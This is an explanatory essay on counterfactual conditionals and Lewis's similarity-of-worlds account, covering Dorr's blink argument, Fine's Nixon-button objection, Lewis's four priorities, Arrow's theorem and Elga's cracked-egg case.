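# Counterfactuals by similarity of worlds: matching the facts or matching the laws

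## Keeping the facts or keeping the laws

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be the case if something, usually something false, were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." The supposition can also be true. A doctor might reason that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now, and conclude that he did take it. People use counterfactuals to look for causes (had Suzy not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered) and to make choices. Philosophers have tried to explain causation, ability and rational choice in terms of them. It is hard to say what makes a counterfactual true, because nobody can observe what did not happen.

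Counterfactuals differ from ordinary "if" sentences about what did happen. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. Someone who says the first sentence takes the murder for granted and wonders who did it. To judge the second, we have to imagine history going differently and decide how much of actual history to keep.

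That decision is harder than it looks, even for a blink. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) begins with a reader who has just finished a sentence and could have blinked one more time while reading it. Suppose she had. If the laws of nature are deterministic, two natural thoughts about this case cannot both be right. One is that the distant past would have been exactly as it was, since an extra blink today makes no difference to the age of the dinosaurs. The other is that the laws would still have held.

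### Worlds, laws and determinism

A possible world is a complete way things could have gone, in every detail and over all of time. The actual world is the way things did go. In some possible worlds the reader blinks again, and in others eyelids never evolve.

Philosophers distinguish a world's particular facts from its laws. A particular fact concerns what happens at some place and time, such as the reader's blinking at noon. A law of nature is general. A law of gravitation, for example, covers the attraction between bodies at every place and time. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* contrasts the common view, on which laws make things happen, with the "best system" view of David Lewis and others, on which laws are the regularities that best systematise everything that ever happens. The conflict about the blink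 arises on either view.

Determinism is the thesis that the laws, together with the complete state of the world in the past, settle everything that happens later. The state must be complete because distant things can affect what happens here. If a woman stays outdoors because a bright star has caught her eye, the light she sees may have been far outside the solar system a month earlier, so the state of the solar system at that time did not settle what she would do. Dorr makes the thesis exact by using history-propositions, each of which gives the whole intrinsic truth about some initial stretch of the world's history. Determinism is then the thesis that any true history-proposition, however early the stretch it covers, together with all the true laws, entails every other truth.

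Determinism is a claim about what follows from what, and it does not imply that anyone could work out the future. It is also different from fatalism, the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does. Whether determinism is true remains open. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, point out that quantum mechanics does not refute it, because two of the leading interpretations, many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic.

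If determinism is true and the reader did not blink again, then the exact past up to this morning and the actual laws together entail that she did not. Any possible world in which she does blink again must therefore differ from the actual world in its past up to this morning or contain an exception to the actual laws. Philosophers call such an exception a miracle, with no religious meaning intended. A miracle is an event in another world that violates the laws of the actual world, but it need not violate the laws of the world in which it occurs.

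Any difference in the past also has to go back a long way. In most deterministic physical theories, the laws and the present state of the world settle the earlier states as well as the later ones. Two worlds that obey the same laws of this kind and differ at one moment therefore differ at every moment. If an extra blink happened without a miracle, the past would have to be different all the way back to the beginning, though the difference could be minute.

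### Lewis's truth condition

Lewis proposed in *Counterfactuals* (1973) that the truth of a counterfactual depends on similarity between worlds. His opening example was that if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over. In some possible worlds, tailless kangaroos stay upright by walking on crutches, but those worlds differ more from the actual one than the supposition requires, so they do not count against the claim.

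"If A, then C" is trivially true when A is true in no possible world. Otherwise, it is true exactly when some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. Philosophers often put this more simply by saying that C is true in the closest worlds where A is true, with "closest" meaning most similar to the actual world. Lewis avoided the simpler wording because there may be no closest worlds. For example, a line just under an inch long could have been longer than an inch, but for every length above an inch, there is another length above an inch that is closer to the actual one.

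The appeal to similarity explains why a counterfactual that is true can become false when its antecedent is made more specific. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true while "If I had struck this match in a room without oxygen, it would have lit" is false, although anyone who strikes a match in a room without oxygen strikes a match. On Lewis's account, the closest worlds where I strike the match have oxygen in the room, and worlds without it are less similar to the actual world. The two conditionals are therefore evaluated at different worlds, so they can differ in truth value.

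But Lewis's condition is incomplete, because worlds can resemble each other in countless respects and it doesn't specify which ones matter more. W. V. Quine's example of Caesar in command during the Korean War shows that different choices can make different counterfactuals true. Someone who has been discussing Caesar's ruthlessness can truly say that he would have used the atom bomb, because they keep his character the same but assume he knows about modern weapons. Someone who has been discussing the weapons Caesar knew can truly say that he would have used catapults, because they keep his knowledge the same too.

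The blink raises the same sort of question about the whole universe. In one world, the past matches the actual past exactly until a moment ago, when a tiny miracle in the reader's brain leads to a blink. In another, the laws hold without exception and the past differs throughout, perhaps only in the positions of particles. The truth condition doesn't settle which world is more similar to the actual one, so anyone who applies it has to supply a ranking.

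### Two ways of taking a counterfactual

People sometimes let the past vary in counterfactuals for reasons unrelated to determinism, so we need to settle which use of counterfactuals is in question before asking which ranking is right. P. B. Downing published the standard example in 1959, and Lewis retold it in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, it seems that Jack would refuse.

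A second line of thought leads to the opposite answer. Jim is proud and would never ask a favour of a man he had just quarrelled with. So if he asked today, there would have to have been no quarrel yesterday. Jack would then be his usual generous self and would help.

Both lines of thought start from the same facts about the two men. In the first, the standard reading, we hold the past fixed until shortly before the supposed event, so we keep yesterday's quarrel in place and reason forward from the request. In the second, a backtracking reading, we reason backward from the request to what would have led up to it, change the earlier events to match, and then reason forward again. Lewis thought people ordinarily favour the standard reading and need some coaxing into the backtracking one, often by a phrase such as "would have to have been".

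Frank Jackson's example of a tenth-floor window, which Dorr uses, shows the danger of mixing the readings. A person looking down at the concrete can fairly say that if she had jumped, the fall would have killed her. Knowing that she has no wish to die, she can also say that if she had jumped, it would only have been because someone had put up a safety net. Each remark is sensible on its own reading, but no reasonable reading makes both true, since she would probably have survived a jump she made only because of the net.

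The standard reading has to let the past vary a little just before the supposed event, and it does. Suppose that someone in New York says "If we were at Wimbledon right now, we would be enjoying the tennis." If she had to hold everything fixed until this very instant, then, as Holguín and Teitel observe, she and her friends would have crossed the Atlantic in less than a second and would be bewildered, if not dead. Speakers tacitly allow enough time for the trip. How much time is vague, but the distant past can stay the same.

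If determinism is true, it sounds undeniable that an extra blink would have to have come from a different chain of causes stretching all the way back. Dorr notes that it sounds just as undeniable that a miracle would have to have occurred. The phrase "would have to have" appears to invite a special reading in both cases, so neither remark is good evidence about what the ordinary counterfactual implies, and the first, backtracking remark does not dispose of the puzzle about the blink. The puzzle concerns the standard reading, on which there are strong reasons to keep the past fixed and also to keep the laws unbroken.

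### Dorr's argument

Dorr turns the conflict into a valid argument, the Counterfactual Consequence Argument. It applies to "normal" people, which excludes gods, time travellers and anyone living near the beginning of time. For the reader who did not blink again, its three premises and conclusion come to this:

- Past: there is a true history-proposition that would still have been true if she had blinked again.
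- Laws: every true law of nature would still have been true if she had blinked again.
- Closure: if certain things would have been true had she blinked again, then whatever follows from them would have been true as well.
- Triviality: if determinism is true, then everything that is in fact true would still have been true if she had blinked again.

Past implies that some complete truth about early history would still have held if the extra blink had occurred, and Laws implies the same of all the laws. Under determinism, these together entail every truth, so Closure implies that every truth would still have held.

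One of those truths is that she did not blink again. Triviality therefore implies that if she had blinked again, she would not have blinked again. Since she would also have blinked again, a contradiction would have been true, and by Closure anything would have followed. In Dorr's example, she would have turned into a butterfly and flown away. One must either reject one of the three premises or accept the conclusion.

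Dorr knows of nobody who has embraced this conclusion, although a few formal theories of branching time come close. Its best defence is that people may tacitly assume indeterminism whenever they think about human choices, so that their counterfactuals about choices break down if the assumption is false. That may be right about choices, but it does not help with dominoes. Given a full description of a row of dominoes in a simple deterministic world, people can say which would have fallen if someone had pushed the third, and which outcomes would not have followed. They are not tacitly assuming indeterminism in this case, so it is hard to believe that all this reasoning is worthless.

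Giving up Closure is little better. There are real doubts about the principle in its most general form. One doubt is about impossible suppositions. If it is impossible for a person to be a poached egg, then the supposition that she is one entails everything, and Closure implies, strangely, that if she had been one, everything would have been true of her. Another doubt is about infinite collections of premises. Suppose that history had a beginning but will have no end. On Lewis's account, for any number of seconds, if history had gone differently somewhere, it would still have been the same for that many seconds from the start, because a later departure makes for a more similar world. Together, these claims entail that history would not have gone differently at all.

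Neither doubt applies to the blink, because an extra blink is possible and the argument needs only two premises under the supposition, one about early history and one that conjoins the laws. Lewis's truth condition guarantees Closure for two premises, as long as any two worlds can be compared for similarity. Suppose that both Past and Laws hold. Then some world u with the extra blink and the actual early history is closer than any blink-world without that history. Likewise, some world v with the extra blink and the actual laws is closer than any blink-world where those laws fail. If u is at least as close as v, the laws must hold in u, because otherwise v would be closer. So u has the extra blink, the actual early history and the actual laws, a combination that determinism excludes. If v is closer than u, the same reasoning shows that v has all three.

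Some philosophers have tried to keep both Past and Laws. Daniel Nolan has tried to do so by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. Gallow also tries to keep both in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, and holds that the standard theories cannot, because each must deny either that the laws would have gone unbroken or that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Anyone who stays with possible worlds and a similarity ranking has to choose which of the two to deny.

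### The two remaining views

Lewis rejected Laws. On his view, called the miracle view, if determinism is true and the reader had blinked again, the past would have been exactly the same until a few seconds before the blink. Then a small miracle would have occurred, probably inside her head, and everything after it would have followed the actual laws. On the law-preserving view, which Dorr defends, the actual laws would have held without exception and the past would have been different all along, even if only microscopically.

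Each side must explain why the principle it rejects is appealing, and Holguín and Teitel describe how each does so with a weaker substitute. A defender of miracles can say that the laws would have held apart from a small, local exception. This would explain why someone who did not run a double-slit experiment yesterday can be sure of the interference pattern she would have seen. A defender of the laws can say that the large-scale past of tables, chairs and countries would have been the same. This would explain why a man who skipped the gym this morning can truly say that a visit would have been his first in months. These ordinary judgments do not decide between the views, because they are compatible with either substitute.

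Holguín and Teitel themselves doubt that there is much to decide. They argue that counterfactuals depend so heavily on context that speakers disregard the laws in some conversations and the past, even the large-scale past, in others. They see no way to define the "ordinary" contexts without either settling the question in one side's favor or making it too esoteric to matter. This is a serious objection to any rule meant for every context, but Dorr's argument still applies. It is valid within each context, so wherever determinism holds and the extra blink counts as possible, Past or Laws must fail, and one can still ask which. Lewis answered this for the standard reading in his 1979 paper by listing the respects of similarity that matter, in order of importance.

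## Nixon's button: how Lewis ranks worlds

Lewis drew up the list in answer to an objection from Kit Fine's 1975 review of *Counterfactuals*. Fine took the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button there would have been a nuclear holocaust" and supposed that no nuclear holocaust ever happens. The sentence can still be true, but Lewis's truth condition seems to make it false. For any world in which Nixon presses the button and the missiles destroy civilisation, we can easily imagine another that seems far more like ours, in which he presses it but the signal fails in the wire and life goes on much as it actually did.

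Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, recalls that he and Fine thought of the objection independently. It seems to rule out every counterfactual on which some event would have made an enormous difference, because a small hitch could always have prevented it. Lewis named it the future similarity objection because it concerns how alike two worlds are after the supposed event. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, agreed with Fine that the sentence about Nixon is true. But he denied that the world with the failed signal is closer in the sense that matters for counterfactuals, and he worked out that sense by comparing worlds.

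### Four worlds where Nixon presses the button

Lewis filled in the story by describing a deterministic world, w0, which may or may not be ours. In w0, Nixon does not press the button at the darkest moment of his last days as president, and no nuclear holocaust ever occurs. The button is connected to a working, fully automatic system that would fire everything in one salvo, and nobody could stop the attack. Some worlds where Nixon does press the button differ from w0 needlessly, such as those where the rockets carry only confetti. Lewis compared four others, each representing a class of similar worlds.

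The world w1 matches w0 in every detail until shortly before the press. Then a small miracle occurs, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in a corner of Nixon's brain. He presses the button, everything afterwards follows the laws of w0, and the holocaust takes place. On the standard reading, this is what we think would have happened, so a ranking that suits that reading has to put w1 ahead of its rivals.

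The world w2 contains no miracles. It obeys the same deterministic laws as w0 but differs from it in the button-press, so it never matches w0 perfectly, even in the remote past. The differences need not shrink as we look further back. Lewis found it hard to imagine two deterministic worlds anything like ours staying only slightly different for long, because a small difference has so many chances to cause a larger one.

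The world w3 begins like w1, with the same past and the same small miracle in Nixon's brain. Soon after he presses the button, a second small miracle makes the signal vanish on its way to the rockets. This is the kind of world Fine had in mind. There is no holocaust, but pressing the button leaves traces. Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and there is less gin in his bottle. A tape has recorded the click, the wire is very slightly warmer, and light bearing the image of his finger is travelling into space. These differences are small, but w3 never matches w0 perfectly again.

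The world w4 also starts like w1, but after Nixon presses the button, an enormous miracle removes every trace of the press. The signal and the fingerprint vanish, the sweat returns to Nixon's fingertip, his memories change, innocent noises replace the click on the tape, and the departing light no longer carries an image of the press. Soon w4 and w0 are exactly alike again, and they stay that way forever.

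| World | Perfect match with w0 | Violations of w0's laws | Approximate match after the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | All of the past until shortly before the press | One small miracle | None on the Earth's surface after the holocaust |
| w2 | None at any time | None | No guarantee of any, before or after |
| w3 | All of the past until shortly before the press | Two small miracles | Very close, at least for a while |
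| w4 | All of time except a short stretch around the press | One small miracle and one big one | Exact likeness once the traces are gone |

### The four priorities

Each rival world is more similar to the actual world than w1 is in one respect. If w1 is still the closest overall, that respect must count for less than w1's advantages over that rival.

World w2 has the advantage of containing no miracle, whereas w1 contains one. But w1 matches w0 perfectly through the whole past and w2 never does, so a long stretch of perfect match has to outweigh a small miracle.

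After Nixon presses the button, w3 is much more like w0 than w1 is, but it requires a second small miracle. Both worlds match w0 perfectly until the same moment and never do so again. So for w1 to count as closer to w0 than w3 does, avoiding even a small miracle has to outweigh close but inexact likeness, including the survival of the human race.

World w4 has nearly an eternity of extra perfect match, but it requires a big miracle. Avoiding a big miracle therefore has to outweigh even perfect match through the entire future.

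Together, these comparisons give Lewis his four priorities, in descending order:

1. Avoid big miracles.
2. Make the region of space and time where the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid small miracles.
4. Approximate match of particular fact has little or no importance, even in matters that people care about greatly.

Fine's objection depends on treating the fourth item as though it came first. Two other candidate worlds also lose to w1. In one, an extra small miracle leads Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, to disconnect the button beforehand. This world loses for the same reason as w3. In the other, the cover-up happens mostly before and during the press, so that Nixon's fingers leave no prints and the tape recorder fails. This world loses for the same reason as w4.

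Lewis also suspected that the likeness between w3 and w0 would not last. Nixon's memoirs might be more sanctimonious in w3, a few hundred readers might become slightly different people, and some of them might make different decisions at crucial moments. This would make the low rank of approximate match easier to accept, but his argument does not depend on it. He left open whether approximate match should count for a little or for nothing, because some examples involving chance suggest the first and others the second.

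The comparisons fix the order of the four items, but they do not show how strict that order is. They show that billions of years of perfect match outweigh one small miracle, but not that one more second of perfect match would outweigh ten such miracles. Lewis spoke of a system of "weights or priorities" and said that plenty of vagueness remained.

### What makes a miracle big

Lewis describes a big miracle as many small ones of different kinds. In w4, removing each kind of trace takes its own unlawful process. Making a pulse of current vanish from a wire is quite unlike rearranging the magnetised grains on a tape, and neither would take the gin out of Nixon's bloodstream or correct his memory. Each part of the cover-up needs a miracle at least as large as the one that made him press the button.

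The number and variety of the violations set w4 apart, and counting the laws broken would not capture this difference. If a few fundamental laws govern everything in w0, the extra neurons and the vanishing fingerprint may well break the same ones. If there is only one fundamental law, every miracle breaks exactly one. Bennett stresses this point and adds a correction he got from Lewis. The 1979 paper describes big miracles as widespread, but some of the miracles that Lewis wanted to count as big turned out to occupy a small region. He therefore dropped the requirement that the violations be spread out but still required them to be many and varied.

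Dividing worlds only by whether they break the laws would be too coarse, because it would put w1 and w4 in the same class. Even someone who judged by everyday standards of likeness would presumably agree with Bennett that a larger and more varied miracle makes a world more different.

### Where the ranking comes from

The rest of the ranking is less natural. Nobody would say that the world with the nuclear war is more like ours because it contains one miracle fewer. Lewis accepted this, but he held that people judge similarity by different standards on different occasions, and that the standard they use for snap judgments need not be the one they use to evaluate counterfactuals. Some respects of similarity may not count at all, just as anyone comparing Wittgenstein's writings with Heidegger's would ignore the ratio of vowels to consonants.

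An argument that Lewis credits to Pavel Tichý and Richard J. Hall shows that he needs two standards of similarity. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, the world would have been very different. It also seems true that if he had pressed it and the signal had died, the world would not have been very different. On Lewis's truth condition, the first claim requires that the closest worlds where Nixon presses the button are very different from ours. The second requires that the closest worlds where he presses it and the signal dies are not very different from ours. Nixon presses the button in those worlds too, so if "different" meant "far away in the ranking", some worlds where he presses it would be closer than the closest ones, which is impossible. "Very different" must therefore express an everyday standard of similarity, while the "if" depends on another standard.

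Lewis therefore started from counterfactuals that people accept, such as the one about the nuclear holocaust, and looked for a similarity ranking of worlds that would make them true. He did not first decide which worlds are similar and then test his truth condition against the result.

Lewis's theory can be accused of circularity, because it explains counterfactuals by similarity between worlds and uses accepted counterfactuals to work out how to rank that similarity. The circle is not vicious, because the four priorities that define the ranking are stated in terms of laws, violations and exact likeness, and accepted counterfactuals serve only as evidence for it.

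A related charge is that the theory is empty, because one can always adjust the ranking to fit whatever people say. That would be a fair complaint if the theory left the ranking unspecified. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), calls similarity left unspecified in this way a "black box" and treats it separately from Lewis's worked-out version, although he rejects both and would replace similarity with conditional chances. Lewis replied that the truth condition alone settles some questions of logic but little about particular cases, and that the truth condition and a definite ranking can be tested together. Bennett also denies that the reply to Fine made the theory trivial. The hypothesis that some relation deserving the name of overall similarity will give the right verdicts is substantive and could be false.

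Bennett reports an example of John Pollock's which shows that Lewis's theory has enough content that it could go wrong. A man left his coat in a cloakroom last night, and it was still there at noon today. For the coat to have gone, a tiny miracle would have been needed in the brain of one of several people, some of whom were near it last night and others this morning. Those miracles are equally small, but a later one leaves a longer perfect match with the actual past. The second priority therefore implies that if the coat had been gone by noon, someone would have taken it this morning. That seems wrong, because a theft last night was just as possible and just as probable. Replacing the strict priorities with weights would not help, because any weight given to a few more hours of match would favour the morning. Lewis would have to say that such small gains do not count.

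The holocaust example also supports the ranking less firmly than it first appears to. Bennett asks why Lewis did not simply ban miracles from the closest worlds. Lewis could have merged the first and third priorities into a single top rule against any miracle, and let overall likeness decide among the lawful worlds. Fine's sentence would still be true, because without a miracle nothing could stop the signal. The case against this simpler ranking comes from comparing w1 with w2, which has nothing to do with the holocaust. Lewis objected that if worlds like w2 were closest, there would be no limit to backtracking. He added, borrowing a point from Bennett's earlier review of *Counterfactuals*, that people know far too little about such altered pasts to tell which counterfactuals would be true. By 1984 Bennett had withdrawn that point as a confusion. So Fine's case shows that a miracle must not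 come between the press and the war, but it takes a separate argument to show that one should come before the press.

### Arrow's theorem and strict priorities

Any ranking of this kind has to combine several respects of similarity into one. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, argue that a theorem about voting limits how anyone can do this. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how to get from the preferences of individuals to a collective ranking of the options from better to worse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* puts it, there are "no such procedures at all" that meet certain conditions. Kroedel and Huber put respects of similarity in the place of voters and possible worlds in the place of options. The conditions then become:

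- If one world is more similar to ours than another in every respect, it is more similar overall.
- The overall comparison of two worlds depends only on how those two compare in each respect, and other worlds make no difference to it.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.
- No respect is a "dictator", that is, no single respect always overrides all the others.

If there are at least three worlds, no method of getting from rankings in each respect to an overall ranking meets all four conditions.

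*It Simply Does Not Add Up* (Morreau 2010) illustrates the difficulty with an example. Alfie, Bozo and Coco each resemble you to some degree, and three respects matter. From most to least like you, the order is Alfie, Bozo, Coco in the first respect, Bozo, Coco, Alfie in the second, and Coco, Alfie, Bozo in the third. Suppose that whoever is more like you in most respects is more like you overall. Then Alfie is more like you than Bozo is, Bozo more than Coco, and Coco more than Alfie, so none of the three is most like you overall.

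Strict priorities avoid such cycles. A lower respect only breaks ties left by the higher ones, as later letters do in alphabetical order. But a strict ordering makes the top priority a dictator. If Lewis's list is strict, any world without a big miracle is closer to ours than any world with one, whatever else is true of them. Kroedel and Huber find dictators implausible in general. If noses were the dictator for similarity between people, Joe Bloggs would be more similar to Caesar than Pompey was, just because his nose was more like Caesar's.

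Their example appeals to everyday likeness between people, but Lewis never claimed that his ranking captures everyday likeness. The absence of big miracles could be a dictator for the standard reading even if the likeness of noses is never one when we compare people. Kroedel and Huber's point about scope is better. Lewis offered the priorities only for the standard reading under determinism, and they suit suppositions about particular events, such as pressing a button. It is far from clear how to extend them to "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over", which singles out no moment for a small miracle. If some counterfactuals call for a balance of respects with no dictator, Arrow's theorem applies to those. Lewis also may not have wanted a strict order. In *Counterfactuals* he seemed to have trade-offs in mind, and in 1986 he said only that there might be priorities instead.

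Kroedel and Huber's way out is to record how similar worlds are in each respect, as well as their order. They imagine a department that hires on publications alone. Alice has a book and forty articles, Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has a book and no articles. Alice gets the job, and if she had declined, Brenda would have got it. In a second case, Alice and Brenda have only two articles each, and nothing else changes. Alice still gets the job, but if she had declined, Charlotte would have got it. In both cases, Charlotte is closer to Alice in books and Brenda is closer to her in articles, so the order in each respect is the same. No method that uses only these orders can give both answers.

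Numerical distances can place Brenda closer to Alice in the first version and Charlotte closer in the second. If each missing article adds 1 to a candidate's distance from Alice and a missing book adds *k*, Brenda's distance is *k* in both versions, while Charlotte's is 40 in the first and 2 in the second. Any whole number from 3 to 39 for *k* therefore gives the result. The general method is to take a weighted sum of distances in the various respects, and it satisfies numerical counterparts of all four conditions.

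Morreau denies that such weights exist. He asks how much closer to your temperature a man who resembles you must come to make up for gaining a pound. Kroedel and Huber reply that the question is hard only because similarity is vague, as baldness is. A man who is heavier and much hotter than you would have to cool only a little to make up for gaining a kilogram, but vastly to make up for gaining a hundred. Rough rates of exchange like these are enough for Lewis, who took similarity between worlds to be vague. In Nixon's case, w1 also remains the closest of the four worlds when weights replace priorities, provided that big miracles get a heavy enough weight, perfect match a lighter one, small miracles a lighter one still and approximate match next to none.

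### Why the past stays fixed

If w1 is the closest world, then had Nixon pressed the button, the past would have been the same until shortly before the press, and the future would have been very different. Lewis could have secured this result by stipulating that the relevant worlds match ours until a short transition period before the supposed event and obey our laws afterwards. He thought that this rule, which is close to one of Frank Jackson's, works well in ordinary cases. But it does not apply to suppositions that concern no particular time, such as gravity obeying an inverse-cube law. It also rules out in advance any dependence of the past on the present, even in time travel stories that careful readers seem to understand. Dorr (2006), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, notes that anyone who builds the direction of time into the rule also has to explain why people use this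 concept rather than one with past and future exchanged.

The four priorities treat past and future alike. A century of perfect match after the press counts for as much as a century before it. If a small miracle after the press could restore perfect match for the rest of time, the resulting world would do as well as w1. Lewis believed that no such world exists. On his view, a small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from w0, but only a big one can make it match w0 perfectly again. The difference between past and future comes from this asymmetry of miracles, which limits the worlds available for comparison.

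Lewis explained it by the number of traces that events leave. A determinant of a fact is a minimal set of conditions at some time that, together with the laws, guarantees the fact. Under determinism, every fact has at least one determinant at every earlier and every later time. Earlier determinants are usually few. If two bullets pierce a man's heart at the same instant, his death has two sufficient causes, but such cases are uncommon, and two is still a small number. Later determinants may be extremely numerous. The light leaving the window, the warmth of the wire and the marks on the tape may each, in enough detail, guarantee that the button went down. If one of these traces could be faked, one can add to it the traces showing that nobody had the means to fake it.

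A miracle has to break the link between a fact and each of its determinants, the conditions that guarantee it. A world needs to break only a few links to diverge from w0, because few earlier conditions guarantee that Nixon does not press the button. To match w0 again after he has pressed it, a world must break far more links, because a vast number of later conditions each guarantee that he did not.

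Lewis saw the same pattern in Karl Popper's observation about waves. When a spherical wave spreads outward from a point, every small piece of it determines what happened at the source. The laws also allow a wave to contract from infinity and vanish at a point, but this never happens.

The asymmetry holds in worlds like ours, but not in every world. In a world containing a single atom, where nothing leaves traces, returning to the original course takes no larger a miracle than leaving it. Bennett shows that the asymmetry can also fail in a complicated world. He takes the state of w1 at the moment of the press and traces its history backward according to the laws of w0. The resulting world has no miracles and a different past from w1, but matches w1 perfectly from the press onward. Relative to that world, w1 starts out different and comes to match it through one small miracle. This does not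 refute Lewis's claim, which concerns worlds that match w0, diverge from it and then match it again. Bennett could not extend his construction to those worlds.

Lewis thought the asymmetry might hold only in our part of space and time. He also regretted that he could not connect it with entropy, the physical quantity whose growth distinguishes later from earlier in processes such as melting and mixing. Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that the ranking often fails to keep the past fixed in cases involving such processes.

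## The cracked egg: whether the ranking leaves the past fixed

At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot frying pan, and by 8:05 the egg is cooked. Elga asks what Lewis's ranking implies about what would have happened if she had not cracked it. On the standard reading, there would have been no cooked egg in the pan at 8:05, but she would still have taken an egg out of the refrigerator at 7:55. Both results hold only if the closest world where she doesn't crack the egg matches the actual world until shortly before 8:00 and differs from it afterwards.

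Lewis would build that world as he built w1 for Nixon. Just before 8:00 a few extra neurons fire in Gretta's brain, she puts the egg back, and everything afterwards follows the actual laws. This is the early-miracle world. The late-miracle world also contains a single miracle, but it happens at 8:05. From then on it matches the actual world perfectly. Before then it has a different history, in which she never cracks the egg.

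None of Lewis's four worlds for Nixon is of this kind. World w4 matches the actual future perfectly, but it also starts with the actual past, so it needs one miracle to leave our history and another to rejoin it. In *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, Pruss (2003) calls the neglect of worlds with a single late miracle the most serious defect in Lewis's treatment of the button.

Lewis thought that a late miracle would have to be enormous because cracking an egg leaves many traces. At 8:05 bits of egg are stuck to the pan, Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbour may have filmed her. The late-miracle world contains all these traces after 8:05. If it contained none of them a moment earlier, the miracle would have to produce the egg, the memory and the recording all at once. Elga argues that the traces could already be there before the miracle.

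### Why eggs do not uncook

To keep the physics simple, Elga supposes that the laws are Newton's, so the state of the world at a time is the position and momentum of every particle. These laws are time-reversible, which means that if they allow a sequence of particle positions, they also allow the reverse sequence. Loewer's *Counterfactuals and the second law* gives the example of a rolling ball that slows to a stop and heats up. The laws also allow a ball at rest to start rolling as it cools, although nobody has ever seen this happen.

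The usual explanation of why we never see this relies on entropy. A system's macrostate is its condition as described by large-scale quantities such as temperature and density. A microstate is its exact condition, particle by particle, and a vast number of microstates realise any one macrostate. On the account that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann, entropy measures how many microstates realise the system's macrostate. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never, or almost never, decreases. Ice melts in warm water because nearly all the microstates that fit a glass of warm water with ice in it lead to melted ice. Both these microstates and the exceptions are infinite in number, so physicists compare the volumes they occupy in phase space, the space of all possible microstates, and the exceptions occupy almost none of it.

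If we take the exact state of the world at 8:05 and reverse the velocity of every particle, Gretta's kitchen looks the same, with a cooked egg in a hot pan, but the particles will now retrace their paths. The egg gives up its heat to the pan and uncooks. Vibrations in the pan converge on its centre, and sound waves close in from all over the room. Together they push the egg into a ball and up into the open shell, which seals around it. All of this obeys the laws, but it depends on exact coordination among countless particles.

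Almost any disturbance would ruin that coordination. Of all the microstates that look like a cooked egg in a hot pan, those that lead to uncooking fill a tiny part of the volume. They are also scattered through it in specks and thin strands, so in nearly every state close to the reversed one, the egg sits in the pan and cools.

Two states can be close because many particles differ slightly, or because only a few particles differ at all. A small miracle has to be local, so Elga needs the further claim that moving a few particles is enough to keep the egg in the pan. He presents this as an empirical claim and supports it by describing how the disturbance would spread. If a few molecules in the pan are slightly out of place, they hit their neighbours at the wrong angles, the neighbours hit others, and soon the pan's surface also strikes the air differently. The converging waves never form, and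 the egg stays in the pan.

How fast the trouble spreads depends on how strongly the parts of the system affect one another. Elga expects the same result for milk mixing into coffee, glasses shattering, water boiling and balloons popping. He does not calculate which molecules to move, but his claim is plausible for any process whose reversal needs many collisions to go exactly right.

### A small miracle at 8:05

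The late-miracle world can now be built in four steps:

1. Keep actual history from 8:05 onwards.
2. Take the actual state of the world at 8:05 and shift a few molecules in the pan.
3. Run the laws backwards from this altered state to get the history before 8:05.
4. Join the two histories at 8:05, where the shift in the molecules is the only violation of the laws.

If we run the laws backwards from the unaltered state, the egg is back in its shell at 8:00. If we start from the altered state instead, the egg stays in the pan, cooling and eventually rotting as we go further back in time.

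In the ordinary direction of time, this history is very strange. Long ago, a puddle of rotten slime formed in the pan. It gradually became less rotten until, at 8:00, it was a cooked egg. Over the next five minutes it warmed up until it looked freshly fried. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's recording formed in equally strange ways, without any cracking to remember or film. To an observer, the particles' motions in each process would seem coordinated to produce the result, but none of these processes breaks a law.

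Elga uses the term "infected region" for the part of the world that the change affects. Just before 8:05 the region is a speck in the pan, and the further back we look, the larger it is. Entropy falls over time inside the region, while things look normal outside it.

Lewis's argument that a huge miracle is needed therefore fails, because it assumes that a world without the cracking has no traces of one before 8:05. By then the late-miracle world is already full of traces of a cracking that never happened, so the miracle only has to move some molecules.

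Each of the two worlds now contains one small miracle and no big one. The early-miracle world matches the actual world perfectly for nearly all of the past, and the late-miracle world matches it for nearly all of the future. If these regions count equally, neither world is closer. On Lewis's truth condition, it is then false that there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05, because a world with a cooked egg and no cracking is as close as any world without a cooked egg.

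The result is worse if the future is longer than the past. Lewis's second priority then favours the late-miracle world, which makes it true that if Gretta had not cracked the egg, it would have been in the pan anyway, after a long time as slime. Pruss points out that the universe may well have a finite past and an infinite future. He finds it absurd that the length of the universe's future should affect everyday counterfactuals.

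### Suppositions that something did happen

Pruss accepts Elga's reasoning but notices that the supposition, that Gretta did not crack the egg, is negative. It holds in the late-miracle world because the egg there has never been whole. Someone who wonders what would have happened if she had not cracked it is probably thinking of an intact egg, in her hand or in the refrigerator. If the supposition includes the intact egg, this late-miracle world no longer satisfies it.

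Lewis cannot easily take this way out. He meant his truth condition to cover every proposition, including negative ones. His theory of causation also depends on negative propositions, because it explains what an event caused in terms of what would have followed if the event had not occurred.

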